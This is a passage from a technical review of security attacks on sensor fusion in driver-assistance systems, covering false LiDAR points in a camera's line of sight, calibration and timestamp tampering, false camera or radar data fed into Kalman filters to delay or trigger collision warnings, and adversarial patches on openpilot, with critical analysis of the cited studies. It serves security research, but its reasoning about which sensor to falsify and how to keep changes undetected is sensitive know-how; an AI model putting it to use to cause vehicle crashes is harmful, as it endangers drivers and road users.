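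The search tool FusED looked for moments when the fusion step was wrong and a sensor was right. It counted a frame as a fusion error if the fused output was off by more than 4 m in distance, 1 m sideways or 2.5 m/s in speed while at least one sensor was within all three limits. The tool then created new traffic scenes from those that had many such frames and came close to a crash. On a straight local road and a curved highway, it found 25 to 58 percent more distinct crashes than the better of two simpler methods, a random search and a search that only tried to cause collisions.

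An attacker with a copy of the software could use the same kind of search to find traffic situations in which a small change to the camera's estimate is enough.

The obvious repair is to let the radar overrule the camera, but the software would still have to choose among several radar tracks. If it took the nearest, a slow vehicle in the next lane could hold the car back indefinitely. The repair that Zhong and colleagues tried, described earlier, avoided a larger share of the crashes under openpilot's default rules than under the MathWorks version, on both roads:

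| Original fusion logic | Local road: crashes avoided | Highway: crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| openpilot default | 43 of 52 | 67 of 78 |
| MathWorks version | 14 of 26 | 13 of 26 |

The default rules probably gained more because the repair changed both their blending method and their treatment of drifting vehicles. The researchers changed the logic only for the last 2.5 seconds of each recorded crash and did not search for new crashes that the repaired logic might cause.

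### False objects on the camera's line of sight

An attacker can also exploit the matching step by giving a false object a real image to match. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly. In the lens geometry used earlier, an object at sideways position $X$ and distance $Z$ appears at the image position

$$x = \frac{f\,X}{Z} = \frac{f\,(kX)}{kZ}$$

so an object $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as far to the side appears at the same place. The box that the camera software draws around a car therefore marks out a pyramid of space, which widens with distance. With its tip cut off, this shape is called a frustum. A false object anywhere inside it has the right direction to be the car in the picture.

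Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that records its surroundings as a cloud of points. They first simulated false points without matching them to the camera's view. Three of four fusion networks generally detected the false object less than 5 percent of the time. The fourth detected it more often, but nearly 40 percent of that network's detections were false even without an attack.

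The defence failed when the researchers put the points in the frustum of a real car. An attack could create a false object for nearly 100 percent of cars 15 to 60 m away, though one network was less vulnerable beyond 40 m. The researchers counted a car as vulnerable if any of the many combinations of distance and number of points worked, so this figure overstates the chance that a single attempt would succeed. In one example, 20 false points 7 m behind a car caused the network to report the car at the false position, despite 238 real points on the car itself.

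The false objects also survived tracking. Hallyburton and colleagues passed the detections to a Kalman filter with a gate. In an intersection scene, they added ten clusters of points over two seconds, and eight passed both the detection network and the gate. The resulting track was about one second from a collision with the victim. In a highway scene, five clusters over one second made a real lead vehicle seem to accelerate away while the true gap stayed constant, which would make adaptive cruise control speed up.

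These tracking results come from simulated attacks. In a physical test, the researchers moved false points nearer and further along the line of sight, but the laser and the victim's scanner were both stationary. In a test with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, they altered recorded simulator data and replayed the resulting commands, which included emergency braking.

### How far the result applies to radar

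Hallyburton and colleagues did not test radar, but the geometry is the same, and radar's coarse angles make it easier to match a false echo to the direction of an object the camera sees. If the software tolerates a one-degree disagreement, a false echo at 40 m can be up to 0.7 m to either side of the camera's line of sight to the object. If the radar doesn't measure height, the software can't check whether the two sensors agree vertically.

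This matters most under an agreement rule. A radar phantom on an empty road has no matching image, but one in front of a real car can be matched to the image of that car. Suppose the real car is 40 m ahead and closing at 10 m/s, and a false echo starts at the same distance but closes at 15 m/s. After one second the false object is at 25 m and the real car at 30 m, a difference that a camera might easily miss. For a closing speed of 15 m/s, the MathWorks rule warns from 46.7 m, so the warning would come as soon as the software accepted the false speed, instead of about 1.5 seconds later.

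Other parts of the LiDAR result do not carry over:

- Because a false echo comes from the direction of the attacker's device, the device has to be in line with the real car, most simply on that car. One beside the road would be in line only briefly.
- The LiDAR in these experiments measured position but not speed, so the attacker did not have to keep the two consistent, as an attack on a radar must.
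- The network in the 20-point example allowed only one object per frustum. A radar would typically list the real car as well, so a false object behind it would have little effect unless the attacker also suppressed the real echo.
- Camera software can estimate distance from the size of the image. In the earlier example, the gate accepted camera distances within about 9 m of a track at 40 m, which limits how far a false echo can drift from the real car and keep its support. At 80 m the camera's error is about four times as large, and so is the attacker's room.

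The success rates for LiDAR are therefore no guide to how often the attack would work on a radar.

### Calibration

Even the direction test relies on exact information about where the two sensors point. Calibration supplies the positions and angles that the software uses to convert both sets of measurements to the same coordinates. If the camera has turned two degrees since the last calibration, its lane boundaries shift by 3.5 m, about the width of a lane, at a distance of 100 m. As noted earlier, an error like this can make the MathWorks program discard a correct radar detection of a stopped car.

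A vertical calibration error changes the camera's distance estimate. Suppose the camera is 1.3 m above a flat road and estimates distance from the point where a car's tyres meet the ground. At 40 m, that point is 1.86 degrees below the horizon. If the calibration is wrong by half a degree, the software may measure 1.36 degrees and calculate a distance of 55 m. The gate in the earlier example would reject this estimate, so one car would become two tracks. The MathWorks program would still warn about the nearer track, which comes from the radar. Under openpilot's older rules, the camera's estimate of 55 m might match another vehicle instead.

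An attacker could cause such errors by bending a sensor's mounting or rewriting the stored calibration values, both of which require access to the car. The extra lens described earlier has a similar effect, because it changes the camera's focal length but not the value stored in the software. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on delaying a warning by deliberately miscalibrating a radar and camera pair. Some systems correct their calibration while the car is moving, which might undo a crude attack.

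### Track rules and assumed errors

The rules for creating and deleting tracks determine how long an attack must last. Two radar reports in a row can confirm a track in the MathWorks program, so a phantom may need only two false reports, 0.05 seconds apart. To hide a vehicle before the program has confirmed its track, an attacker has to keep suppressing at least two of every three updates from both sensors. Once the track exists, the attacker has to suppress five updates in a row, and two detections after the attack are enough to bring the track back.

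Tightening these rules has drawbacks. Requiring ten detections would delay a phantom by half a second, but also the warning for a car that cuts in. Keeping lost tracks longer makes a vehicle harder to hide but also preserves errors. If an attacker distorts a track's speed by 2 m/s and then blocks both sensors for three seconds, the predicted position is off by 6 m at the end.

Larger assumed sensor errors also widen the gate. If the designer of the earlier gate assumes a radar error of 1 m instead of 0.5 m to avoid losing tracks in heavy clutter, the limit grows from about 2.1 m to 3.4 m, so each false measurement can deviate about 1.3 m further.

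Fixed assumptions also leave the weights unchanged when a sensor gets worse. If the software gives the radar 97 percent of the weight and the camera 3 percent, it keeps those weights even when interference makes the radar less accurate than the camera.

### Old measurements that look current

A measurement can also be wrong because it is late. If the gap is closing at 20 m/s, a camera report that is 200 ms old gives a distance that is wrong by

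$$20\ \text{m/s} \times 0.2\ \text{s} = 4\ \text{m}$$

An out-of-date camera report can place a car at 44 m when it is now 40 m away. The report looks valid because its box, label and distance were all correct when the camera recorded the image, and the error is within the camera's gate of about 9 m. If the software gives the camera 3 percent of the weight, the fused distance is only 12 cm too long, but with equal weights, as in the MathWorks tutorial, it is 2 m too long. A matching rule might instead assign the report to a different vehicle near 44 m.

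A single radar report that is off by 4 m would fail the radar's narrower gate. But if every radar report is equally late, the prediction is late too, so the gate detects nothing. The warning then comes 0.2 seconds late, out of the 3.8 seconds the MathWorks rule allows at this speed. Small delays can matter more in heavy traffic. Zhong and colleagues found that lag between the simulator and openpilot could decide whether a crash occurred, and they had to remove it to make the crashes repeatable.

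Fusion software usually pairs measurements by timestamp. For example, it may pair an image with a radar report if their timestamps are no more than 0.1 seconds apart. This test doesn't check the contents of the measurements, so an old image with a new timestamp passes.

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) describe an attack on this step, called DejaVu, in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They assume the attacker has already entered the car's internal network through the diagnostic port, a remote software flaw or a component compromised during manufacture. The attacker can then misalign the camera and LiDAR data in time, without altering the images or scans themselves, by disturbing the shared clock, forging timestamps, or impersonating a sensor and resending its old data with new timestamps.

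They demonstrated the clock attack on four small computers connected by automotive Ethernet. One replayed camera recordings, another replayed LiDAR recordings, a third fused the two, and the fourth was the intruder. The devices follow whichever one advertises the best clock, and the protocol has no built-in way to verify the claim. The intruder took over as the master clock and repeatedly set the time back. The fusion computer then paired data recorded more than 0.1 seconds apart, although their timestamps were within that limit. Kakade, Chou and Torcato (2022), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Time Synchronization in Automotive Ethernet*, had earlier simulated other failures of such a network, including an attack on one of its switches.

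Shahriar and colleagues delayed the inputs of three research networks to measure the effect on perception. The detection scores below are average precision, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 100. The tracking score also falls when the network confuses one car with another.

| Network | Delay | Effect on the score for cars |
|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, detection | LiDAR, 1 frame | Fell from 84.1 to 9.7 |
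| MVXNet, detection | Camera, up to 5 frames | Almost none |
| BEVFusion, detection | LiDAR, 1 frame | Fell from 88.8 to 30.5 |
| BEVFusion, detection | Camera, 1 frame | Fell by 7.4% |
| BEVFusion, detection | Both, 1 frame | Fell from 88.8 to 9.6 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking | Camera, 3 frames | Fell by 73% |
| MMF-JDT, tracking | Both, 5 frames | Fell by 1.4% |
| MMF-JDT, tracking | Both, random delays | Fell by 60.5% |

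The score could fall from 84.1 to 9.7 even if the network still found most cars. The recordings come from KITTI, a public collection whose standard scoring counts a car as detected only if the predicted box overlaps the real one by at least 70 percent. A KITTI frame lasts about 0.1 seconds, in which a car closing at 10 m/s moves 1 m. Shifting a 4 m long box by 1 m reduces the overlap to 60 percent. If the study used this standard, a network that found every car but placed each one 1 m too far away would score zero, but a collision warning would come only 0.1 seconds late.

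The researchers also replayed old LiDAR scans to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The only camera they list for the simulated car was for traffic lights, so these runs are better evidence of the danger of old LiDAR data than of a weakness in fusion.

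These results all concern LiDAR, not radar, and the researchers did not test a physical vehicle. Pairing by timestamp would be just as vulnerable with radar, but the effect could be much larger or smaller. The detection networks relied on LiDAR for precise outlines, which a car radar does not provide. Radar does measure closing speed, which the software can use to correct a delayed distance measurement, but only if the length of the delay is available to it.

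### Attacks from the roadside and from inside the car

An attacker has the most direct control over the links between the sensors and the fusion computer, where they can rewrite the measurements. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a more limited intruder who controls one sensor's data packets but has no access to the rest of the car's software. The intruder knows the packet format and can change timestamps, drop packets or add false ones, but does not know where other vehicles are. Basic checks on the number of points and the timing of packets limit what the intruder can send.

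In tests on a car with cameras and LiDAR, tampering with only the camera had little effect on safety, because the fusion software relied on LiDAR for position. Tampering with the LiDAR could cause emergency braking or a collision in simulation. The camera result may not apply to a car with radar and camera, because under rules like openpilot's older ones, the software uses the camera to determine whether a vehicle is there.

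| Target | From outside the car | With access to the car | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Shift the camera's estimate, or add an echo in line with a real car | Change reported positions | Simulated radar and camera, without an attacker; LiDAR attacks |
| Calibration | Little opportunity | Move a sensor or change stored values | No direct test |
| Timing | Little opportunity | Disturb the clock or forge timestamps | LiDAR and camera only |
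| Track rules and assumed errors | Time false signals to suit them | Change the settings | LiDAR attacks on a Kalman filter |
| Data links | None without a remote software flaw | Change, delay or replace messages | LiDAR and camera |

In Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022), Miroslav Pajic, one of the researchers behind the line-of-sight attack, sees little risk that someone will set up lasers to deceive cars passing on a highway. He worries more that hackers might learn to create the false points without a laser, because they could then attack many vehicles at once.

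An intruder with wide access to the car might not need to deceive the fusion step, because sending the brakes a false command would be simpler if the car accepts it. Timing and data attacks make more sense for someone who controls only a sensor or its network connection, or who wants the crash to look like an ordinary perception error.

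## Can false data from one sensor control the fused warning?

If an intruder can rewrite only one sensor's data, the other sensor still measures correctly. Whether it protects the driver depends first on how much weight each sensor has in the fused result. In the earlier example of a car 40 m ahead, the camera had about 2.7 percent of the weight and the radar about 97.3 percent. Adding 10 m to the camera's distance would raise the fused distance by about 0.3 m, while adding 10 m to the radar's distance would raise it by about 9.7 m. With the equal weights of the MathWorks tutorial, either change would raise it by 5 m.

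If the false errors at different sensors are independent, an attacker does the most damage by putting all the error into the sensor with the least noise. Lu and Niu (2017) proved this in *A Study Of Optimal False Information Injection Attack On Dynamic State Estimation* for a Kalman filter that tracks an object with several position sensors, when the attacker's random errors have a limited total variance. Coordinated errors can do more damage. With two equally weighted sensors, splitting the variance between coordinated errors moves the estimate about 41 percent further than putting it all into one sensor.

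A camera with little influence on the fused distance can still control the warning because it had about 96 percent of the weight in the fused sideways position. Adding 2 m to the camera's measurement of the lead vehicle's sideways position moves the fused position by 1.9 m, which can make the vehicle appear to be outside the lane. The MathWorks program would then stop warning about that vehicle, even if the radar measured its distance accurately.

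A gate limits sudden changes better than gradual ones. In the earlier example, the gate accepted camera distances within about 9 m of the prediction and radar distances within about 2 m. A false camera distance barely moves the track, so the gate stays centred near the true distance and the intruder can shift the fused distance by only about 0.25 m. But a false radar distance that grows slowly gradually pulls the track away from the true distance. Once the tracked distance is about 9 m too long, the gate starts to reject the camera's correct measurements.

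In the MathWorks program, those camera detections would then start a second track at the true distance, and the program would warn about that nearer track. But an intruder who kept the distance error just under 9 m would avoid creating the second track, and at a closing speed of 10 m/s the warning would still come almost 0.9 seconds late.

### How a false measurement spreads through the Kalman filter

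The same equations that update the track also determine what happens to an injected error. Let $\hat{x}_t$ be the filter's prediction without an attack and $\tilde{x}_t$ its prediction with one. The vector $\delta_t$ holds whatever the intruder adds to the measurements $y_t$. Combining the correct and predict steps from earlier gives

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = A(I - H_tC)\,\hat{x}_t + AH_t\,y_t$$

$$\tilde{x}_{t+1} = A(I - H_tC)\,\tilde{x}_t + AH_t\,(y_t + \delta_t)$$

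Subtracting the first line from the second gives the error that the attack causes, $e_t = \tilde{x}_t - \hat{x}_t$:

$$e_{t+1} = A(I - H_tC)\,e_t + AH_t\,\delta_t$$

The measurements $y_t$ have cancelled out, the matrices $A$ and $C$ are constants, and the designer can compute the gain $H_t$ in advance. So if the intruder alters only the camera's data, the error develops in the same way whatever the radar measures.

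The radar still has an effect, because its assumed accuracy is part of the gain. A higher assumed accuracy reduces the influence of the camera's data and makes old errors fade faster. But the designer sets this accuracy beforehand, and the camera's influence doesn't decrease when its data become less believable. A camera error of 20 m/s moves the estimate ten times as far as an error of 2 m/s.

Lu and Niu write the accumulated error as a sum with one term for each injection. In earlier work, they had found that the effect of a single injection fades to zero, while a continuous injection tends towards a steady error. The example filter from earlier shows both. For distance alone, it gave about 60 percent of the weight to its own prediction, 39 percent to the radar and 1 percent to the camera. Suppose these weights stay fixed and the intruder adds 10 m to one sensor's distance at every update:

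| Altered sensor | Error after 1 update | After 2 updates | Steady error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.11 m | 0.17 m | 0.27 m |
| Radar | 3.9 m | 6.2 m | 9.7 m |

With the filter, the error takes a few updates to reach its full size, but the final values are the same as with the simple weighted average. After the intruder stops, each update removes about 40 percent of the remaining error, so about 8 percent is left after five updates (a quarter of a second).

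This assumes that every measurement reaches the filter. If a gate rejects some of them, the gain changes at those moments, and the radar's measurements can then affect the error.

### Delaying a warning with false camera data

Ma and colleagues used these equations to plan an attack on a forward collision warning. They recorded drives in the CARLA simulator at 20 steps a second, passed the measurements to the filter described earlier, and applied the MathWorks warning rule to its output. The attacker knew the filter's parameters and could change the camera's distance and speed measurements, but not the radar's.

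At each step, the attack software sees the current measurements and extrapolates the coming ones from them. It computes the smallest series of changes that would produce the desired warning outputs, applies only the first change, and repeats the calculation at the next step. Engineers call this method model predictive control. "Smallest" here refers to the sum of the squared changes over the attack,

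$$J = \sum_t \delta_t^\top \delta_t$$

The false distances must also lie between 0 and 75 m, and the false relative speeds between −30 and 30 m/s. Before a chosen target interval begins, the output must be the same as it would be without an attack. The software can break this requirement, at a heavy penalty, if no other solution exists.

In the crash scenario, a car drives at 27 m/s behind a lead vehicle at 17 m/s. Without an attack, the output is yellow until step 98 and then turns red. The simulated driver takes 1.2 seconds, or 24 steps, to react and starts braking at step 122, 14.57 m behind the lead vehicle. Braking at 0.4 $g$, the car gets 12.76 m closer before it slows to 17 m/s, so it does not hit the lead vehicle.

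The attack turned the first ten red warnings, from step 98 to step 107, green and left the earlier yellow ones unchanged. (One sentence of the paper gives red as the desired colour in this scenario, but the set-up and the rest of the results show it was green.) As a result, the driver did not start braking until step 132, with 9.58 m left, and the cars collided. Most of the changes were to the camera's speed readings. They began at about step 70, well before the first red warning was due, and became much larger at the start of the target interval.

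With 9.58 m of braking at 0.4 $g$, the cars would collide, but at a closing speed of only about 5 m/s, half of what it would be without braking. A driver who braked at 0.6 $g$ would need only 8.5 m and would avoid the collision.

The warning rule also leaves the simulated driver almost no margin, because the driver reacts and brakes exactly as the rule assumes. The car has 1.8 m to spare only because the first red warning came slightly early, at about 26.6 m instead of 24.8 m. Suppressing four warnings would have been enough to cause a collision in this model.

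### Causing a false warning

In the second scenario, the lead vehicle travels at 28 m/s and the car at 27 m/s, so the output should stay green. Another car follows 7 m behind, also at 27 m/s. The attacker wants red warnings from step 100 to step 139, which would make the driver brake for two seconds. If the driver behind is distracted and doesn't react, the gap shrinks by 7.84 m in that time and the car behind hits the braking one.

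The attack produced a red warning at every target step except the first, and Ma and colleagues verified that the collision still followed. This time, the attack also turned some earlier green outputs yellow. They consider this side effect minor because their simulated driver doesn't brake for yellow and many production cars show the driver only the red warning.

The attacker mostly reduced the camera's distance and speed readings, as expected. From step 88 to step 96, however, the attacker raised the speed and then lowered it abruptly. This drop made the filter estimate that the lead vehicle was braking extremely hard. The estimated relative acceleration fell from 8.1 m/s² at step 96 to −16 m/s² at step 97, and then stayed near −30 m/s² until the target interval. This lowered the estimated speed to about −10 m/s.

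An acceleration of −30 m/s² is about 3 $g$, roughly three times what ordinary car tyres can provide on a dry road. Each false measurement was within the permitted range, but together they described an impossible motion. A simple limit on estimated acceleration might have exposed this version of the attack.

### What advance planning adds

Ma and colleagues varied the time the attacker had before the target interval from zero to five seconds. Most of the improvement came with the first 1.25 seconds, or 25 steps:

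| | Crash scenario | False-warning scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds of the car and the lead vehicle | 27 and 17 m/s | 27 and 28 m/s |
| Output without an attack | Yellow, then red from step 98 | Green |
| Desired output | Green for 10 steps | Red for 40 steps |
| Failures without planning | 1 of 10 | 3 of 40 |
| Failures with 1.25 seconds of planning | 0 of 10 | 1 of 40 |
| Earlier outputs changed by the planned attack | 0 of 25 | 14 of 25 |

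In the crash scenario, planning also reduced the total change $J$ by about 38 percent. The paper presents planning as what makes the attack succeed, but its own driver model does not support this for the crash scenario. The model restarts the reaction time whenever the output changes, so one wrong output among the ten would make braking start at most one step earlier, and the cars would still collide.

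The conclusion is doubtful for the false warning too. The paper counts three failures as too many because the driver would then brake for only 1.85 seconds, and the gap would shrink by 6.7 m instead of the full 7 m. But by then the car would be about 7 m/s slower than the one behind and only 0.3 m ahead of it. They would collide about 0.04 seconds later unless the driver behind reacted at that moment.

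A cruder attack, which always pushes the camera's distance and speed readings as far as the limits allow, controlled the target interval about as well as the planned attack. With 1.25 seconds of lead time, it achieved every desired output in both scenarios. However, it changed 23 of the 25 earlier outputs in the crash scenario and all 25 in the false-warning scenario, where it turned green to red. In the crash scenario, its total change was about 30 times as large as the planned attack's. An attacker can therefore control this filter's warning without planning, but needs planning to keep the earlier outputs normal.

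### How much the result depends on the weights

Ma and colleagues also tested the crash scenario with a limit on the size of each change the attacker made, in metres for distance and metres per second for speed. With a limit of 14, the attacker achieved none of the ten green outputs, and with 16, only four. The smallest whole-number limit that allowed all ten was 18. With tighter limits, the attacker also had to start earlier.

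A value of 18 suggests that the filter gave the camera's speed about as much weight as the radar's. The output turns green only when the gap no longer appears to be closing, so the estimated relative speed has to rise from −10 m/s to zero. If the filter averaged the two sensors' speeds, the camera's speed would have to be wrong by 20 m/s. The attacker needs a slightly smaller error if they plan ahead and also change the distance. Equal weights for speed would match the tutorial's equal weights for distance.

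A supplier would have good reason to trust the radar's Doppler measurement more. If the typical speed error is 2 m/s for the camera and 0.1 m/s for the radar, the camera gets about 0.25 percent of the weight, and an 18 m/s error in its speed measurement moves the weighted average by less than 0.05 m/s. With such weights, the attack would almost certainly fail within the permitted range of measurements.

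But the estimated speed would then depend almost entirely on the radar. As calculated earlier, a fused closing speed of 8 m/s instead of 10 m/s delays the warning by 0.7 seconds. An intruder who controls the radar's data could cause this delay by lowering the radar's speed reading by just over 2 m/s. Better weights therefore make the warning less vulnerable to false camera data but more vulnerable to false radar data. Ma and colleagues say their method would work with either sensor, and they chose the camera because neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

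### Whether a complete system would accept the false data

Ma and colleagues left out association, so no gate could reject the false measurements. A gate that accepts speeds within three typical errors of the prediction, as the earlier example did for distance, would let through a change of 18 m/s only if the designer had assumed a camera speed error of at least about 6 m/s. With a narrower gate, the program would reject the camera's data and update the track from the radar alone, and the warning would come on time.

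The paper uses "stealthy" to mean only that the warning outputs before the target interval stay the same, even if the data look abnormal. At the limit of 18, the camera's data would indicate a gap opening at 8 m/s while the radar's indicated one closing at 10 m/s. Comparing the two directly would very probably reveal so large a difference, although the experiment did not include this test. The filter doesn't make this comparison. It calculates how far each sensor's measurement is from the filter's prediction, but uses the result only to correct the estimate.

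An attacker could probably have delayed the warning with much smaller changes. The driver model treats yellow and green alike, so the attack only had to keep the warning yellow, without making the gap appear to widen. Just before the tenth suppressed warning ends, the lead vehicle is about 22 m away. At that distance, the warning is yellow for any closing speed below about 9.3 m/s, so the attacker would have to lower the estimated closing speed by roughly 1 m/s. With the camera and radar weighted equally, that takes a camera error of about 2 m/s. A camera might well make errors of this size in normal driving, so a comparison with the radar would be much less likely to expose this attack than the published one.

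The attacker also had unusually easy access, because the attack software wrote the false numbers directly into the filter's input. An attacker outside the car would have to make the camera produce a particular distance and speed twenty times a second, and no printed pattern has been shown to do this. Ma and colleagues leave this step to future research.

Some evidence from other devices suggests that physical signals can mislead a Kalman filter. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, describes work by Nashimoto and colleagues on a filter that estimates tilt from an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer. It concludes that fusion makes simple signal injection harder but that a well-designed signal can still corrupt the result. Tilt sensors have little in common with a car's camera, however, so this is weak evidence of how hard it would be to corrupt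 the fused result in a car on the road.

The simulated measurements were also cleaner than real ones. The camera's distances came from the simulator's depth map instead of the size of the vehicle in the image, and the researchers replaced outliers and filled in missing values before running the filter. Real camera data would make it harder for an attacker to predict upcoming measurements, but its larger normal errors might help hide the attacker's changes.

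### False camera images in openpilot's cruise control

In their study of openpilot's cruise control, Zhou and colleagues altered the camera image instead of the numbers calculated from it. They assumed the attacker had installed malware on the device, for example through a compromised software update. The malware adds a faint pattern to the part of each image that shows the lead vehicle. It recalculates the pattern as the vehicle moves, so the neural network's distance estimate gradually becomes too large and the cruise control accelerates.

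The malware is designed to wait until the car is moving faster than the lead vehicle and following it at less than a safe headway (typically 2 to 3 seconds). Acceleration is most likely to cause a collision at this point.

The researchers tested the attack on openpilot 0.8.9 in CARLA. The car approached a lead vehicle at 60 mph (97 km/h) from 75 m away, while the lead vehicle drove steadily, slowed down or sped up. With no emergency braking and no driver able to intervene, the attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs. Random patterns caused collisions in 0.7 percent of runs. The optimised pattern caused them in 3.5 percent when the malware started it at random times, so the timing mattered as much as the pattern.

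They then added a simulated driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, limits on the acceleration that openpilot could command, and an emergency braking system:

| Emergency braking | Runs in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Switched off | 100% |
| On, with the altered camera images | 89.6% |
| On, with a separate, unaltered camera | 48.7% |

With a separate camera, the safety functions intervened in every run, but in almost half of the runs the gradual approach left too little time to prevent a collision. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* also stresses the importance of independent sensors for emergency braking.

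The simulated driver probably made the attack look more effective than it would be on the road. This driver responded to warnings, abnormal speed or acceleration, and visible disturbances in the displayed image. A real driver looking through the windscreen could also notice the car getting too close to the one ahead.

Zhou and colleagues also tried malware that sends false acceleration commands instead of deceiving the camera. It succeeded in 99.5 percent of runs without emergency braking but in only 20.3 percent with it. The false commands changed the car's speed more abruptly than the camera attack did and left the emergency braking system's camera images intact. An intruder who can control the car directly may therefore still have a reason to falsify its camera images.

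The attack also affected openpilot's distance estimates outside the simulator. In 200 videos of real highway driving, it raised them by an average of 18.7 m when the lead vehicle was less than 20 m away, 14.5 m at 40 to 60 m, and 3.7 m beyond 80 m. In a real car parked 10 to 50 m behind another, the average error was 16.2 m. These errors are in the neural network's estimate, before any correction by radar. For safety reasons, the researchers did not try to cause a collision with a real car.

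### Adding a radar to openpilot

openpilot's standard simulation has no radar, so Zhou and colleagues built one. They grouped the simulated radar's points into objects and passed each object's average distance and speed to openpilot's fusion step as an independent input. In normal driving, the distance error with this arrangement was 0.81 m. During the attack, fusion made the error smaller but did not prevent collisions.

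This is the most direct evidence on whether a correctly working radar protects openpilot from false camera images, but it is limited. The paper illustrates the effect of fusion with a single example and gives no success rates for the same runs with and without the radar, so readers can't calculate how many collisions the radar prevented, if any, or how much it delayed the others. The researchers also simulated the radar themselves rather than using one from a production car.

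The researchers suggest that the Kalman filter was responsible because it doesn't correct a small error that always points in the same direction. They had limited the pattern's strength according to the filter's noise settings so that fusion wouldn't correct it. But this limit applies to pixel brightness, and a faint pattern can cause a large distance error. Average errors of 14 to 19 m are far too large to pass as ordinary noise at distances under 60 m.

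openpilot's matching rule offers another possible explanation. Version 0.8.5 relied on the camera alone when no radar track matched the camera's estimate. If version 0.8.9 worked in the same way, the radar would have corrected the distance while the camera's error was small. Once the error became too large for any radar track to match, the software would have ignored the radar and accelerated towards the lead vehicle. This would account for both the smaller error and the collisions, but confirming it would take a record of which sensor openpilot used at each moment of the attack.

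## Do learned fusion networks hold up when one sensor, or every sensor, is attacked?

Anyone can read openpilot's matching rule and work out where it might fail. Researchers look for weaknesses in a learned fusion network by corrupting one sensor's data and counting how many more mistakes it makes.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou and colleagues did this with five published camera-radar networks. (The openpilot study discussed above is by a different Zhou.) Two of them, CRN and RADIANT, detect objects. The other three, RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN, estimate how far away each part of the scene is. All five ran on driving recordings from nuScenes.

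The researchers corrupted one sensor's data at a time. They altered the camera images with three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs like those that sound can cause in a stabilised camera, and the distortion of an extra lens. They altered the radar data by falsifying distances, adding false points or removing real ones.

### Average precision and depth error

If the software accepts only a detector's most confident reports, it registers few false objects but misses more real ones. Average precision, the score used earlier for delayed sensor data, reflects both kinds of error. Here it ranges from 0 to 1.

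Suppose four cars are in view. The detector's reports, from most to least confident, are a real car, another real car, a false one, a third real car and another false one. Up to the first real car, all the reports are correct, and the same is true up to the second. Up to the third, three of four reports are correct. The detector never finds the fourth car, which counts as zero. The average precision is

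$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0}{4} = 0.69$$

If an attack hides the second car, the score falls to 0.42. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these scores over all object classes, such as cars and pedestrians. nuScenes counts a report as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the real object's centre, and averages the results over several such distances from 0.5 to 4 m.

For networks that estimate distance, the mean depth error is the average difference between the estimated and true distances. The study also reports a version that squares the errors before averaging, which gives large errors more weight.

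### Blurred images and false radar data

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. At its strongest setting, it cut CRN's mAP from 0.473 to 0.353. Radar distances that were wrong by 200 percent cut it only from 0.575 to 0.530. The scores without an attack differ between the camera and radar experiments, and the paper doesn't explain why, so only the relative changes are comparable:

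| Network | Measure | Strong Gaussian blur | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points removed | 50% false radar points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN | mAP | −25% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RADIANT | mAP | −25% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| RC-PDA | Mean depth error | +92% or +130% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave | Mean depth error | +417% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN | Mean depth error | +96% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

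(The paper lists two sets of blur results for RC-PDA.)

The smallest changes in the radar columns may be noise. For example, both detectors scored slightly higher after 10 percent false points were added, with CRN rising from 0.575 to 0.582, but the false data are unlikely to have helped.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that moderate camera attacks are enough to cause severe failures. They report that the weakest vertical motion blur raised the depth error by 251 percent, but that was for Cam&mmWave, the most sensitive network. The same blur raised DORN's error by 104 percent and RC-PDA's by 37 or 48 percent.

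### How much the detectors lost in the view ahead

The 25 percent loss probably understates the damage to the view ahead. The nuScenes car has six cameras that together cover all directions, and the researchers altered only the front camera's images.

At the strongest settings of six of the eight camera attacks, CRN's mAP was between 0.353 and 0.358 and RADIANT's was 0.271 or 0.272, which is about 75 percent of each network's score without an attack. Because two differently built networks kept the same fraction under six different attacks, both probably detected almost nothing through the front camera and got the remaining 75 percent from the five unaltered ones.

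This is an inference, because the paper gives no separate scores for the front camera. If it is correct, the radar was almost useless as a backup, even though its data were intact. It would also explain why moderate blur harmed the detectors nearly as much as strong blur, since moderate blur would have left little performance to lose.

### Why false radar data had so little effect

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' design. A camera image is dense, while the radar in these recordings supplies only scattered points. The detectors commonly use the image to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If an attacker moves a radar point from 20 to 60 m, the point no longer matches the car in the image, so the network discards it. The distance-estimating networks likewise use only radar points that they can assign to part of the image with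 enough confidence. Learned weights further reduce the influence of doubtful points.

This filtering resembles openpilot's default policy, in which a radar track has no effect unless the camera has found a vehicle. The filtering protects the detectors from stray radar points but also prevents good radar data from making up for a bad image. The researchers inferred this explanation from the networks' structure and did not test it by switching off the filtering.

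Other networks depend mainly on radar. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, placed small objects near a vehicle in recorded scenes. They changed the objects' colours, which affects only the camera, or their orientation, which mainly affects the radar. They then measured how far each change could move a network's confidence in the vehicle:

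| Network | Camera's share of the effect | Radar's share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| CRFNet | 77% | 23% |
| LFusion | 31% | 69% |
| RRPN | 1% | 99% |

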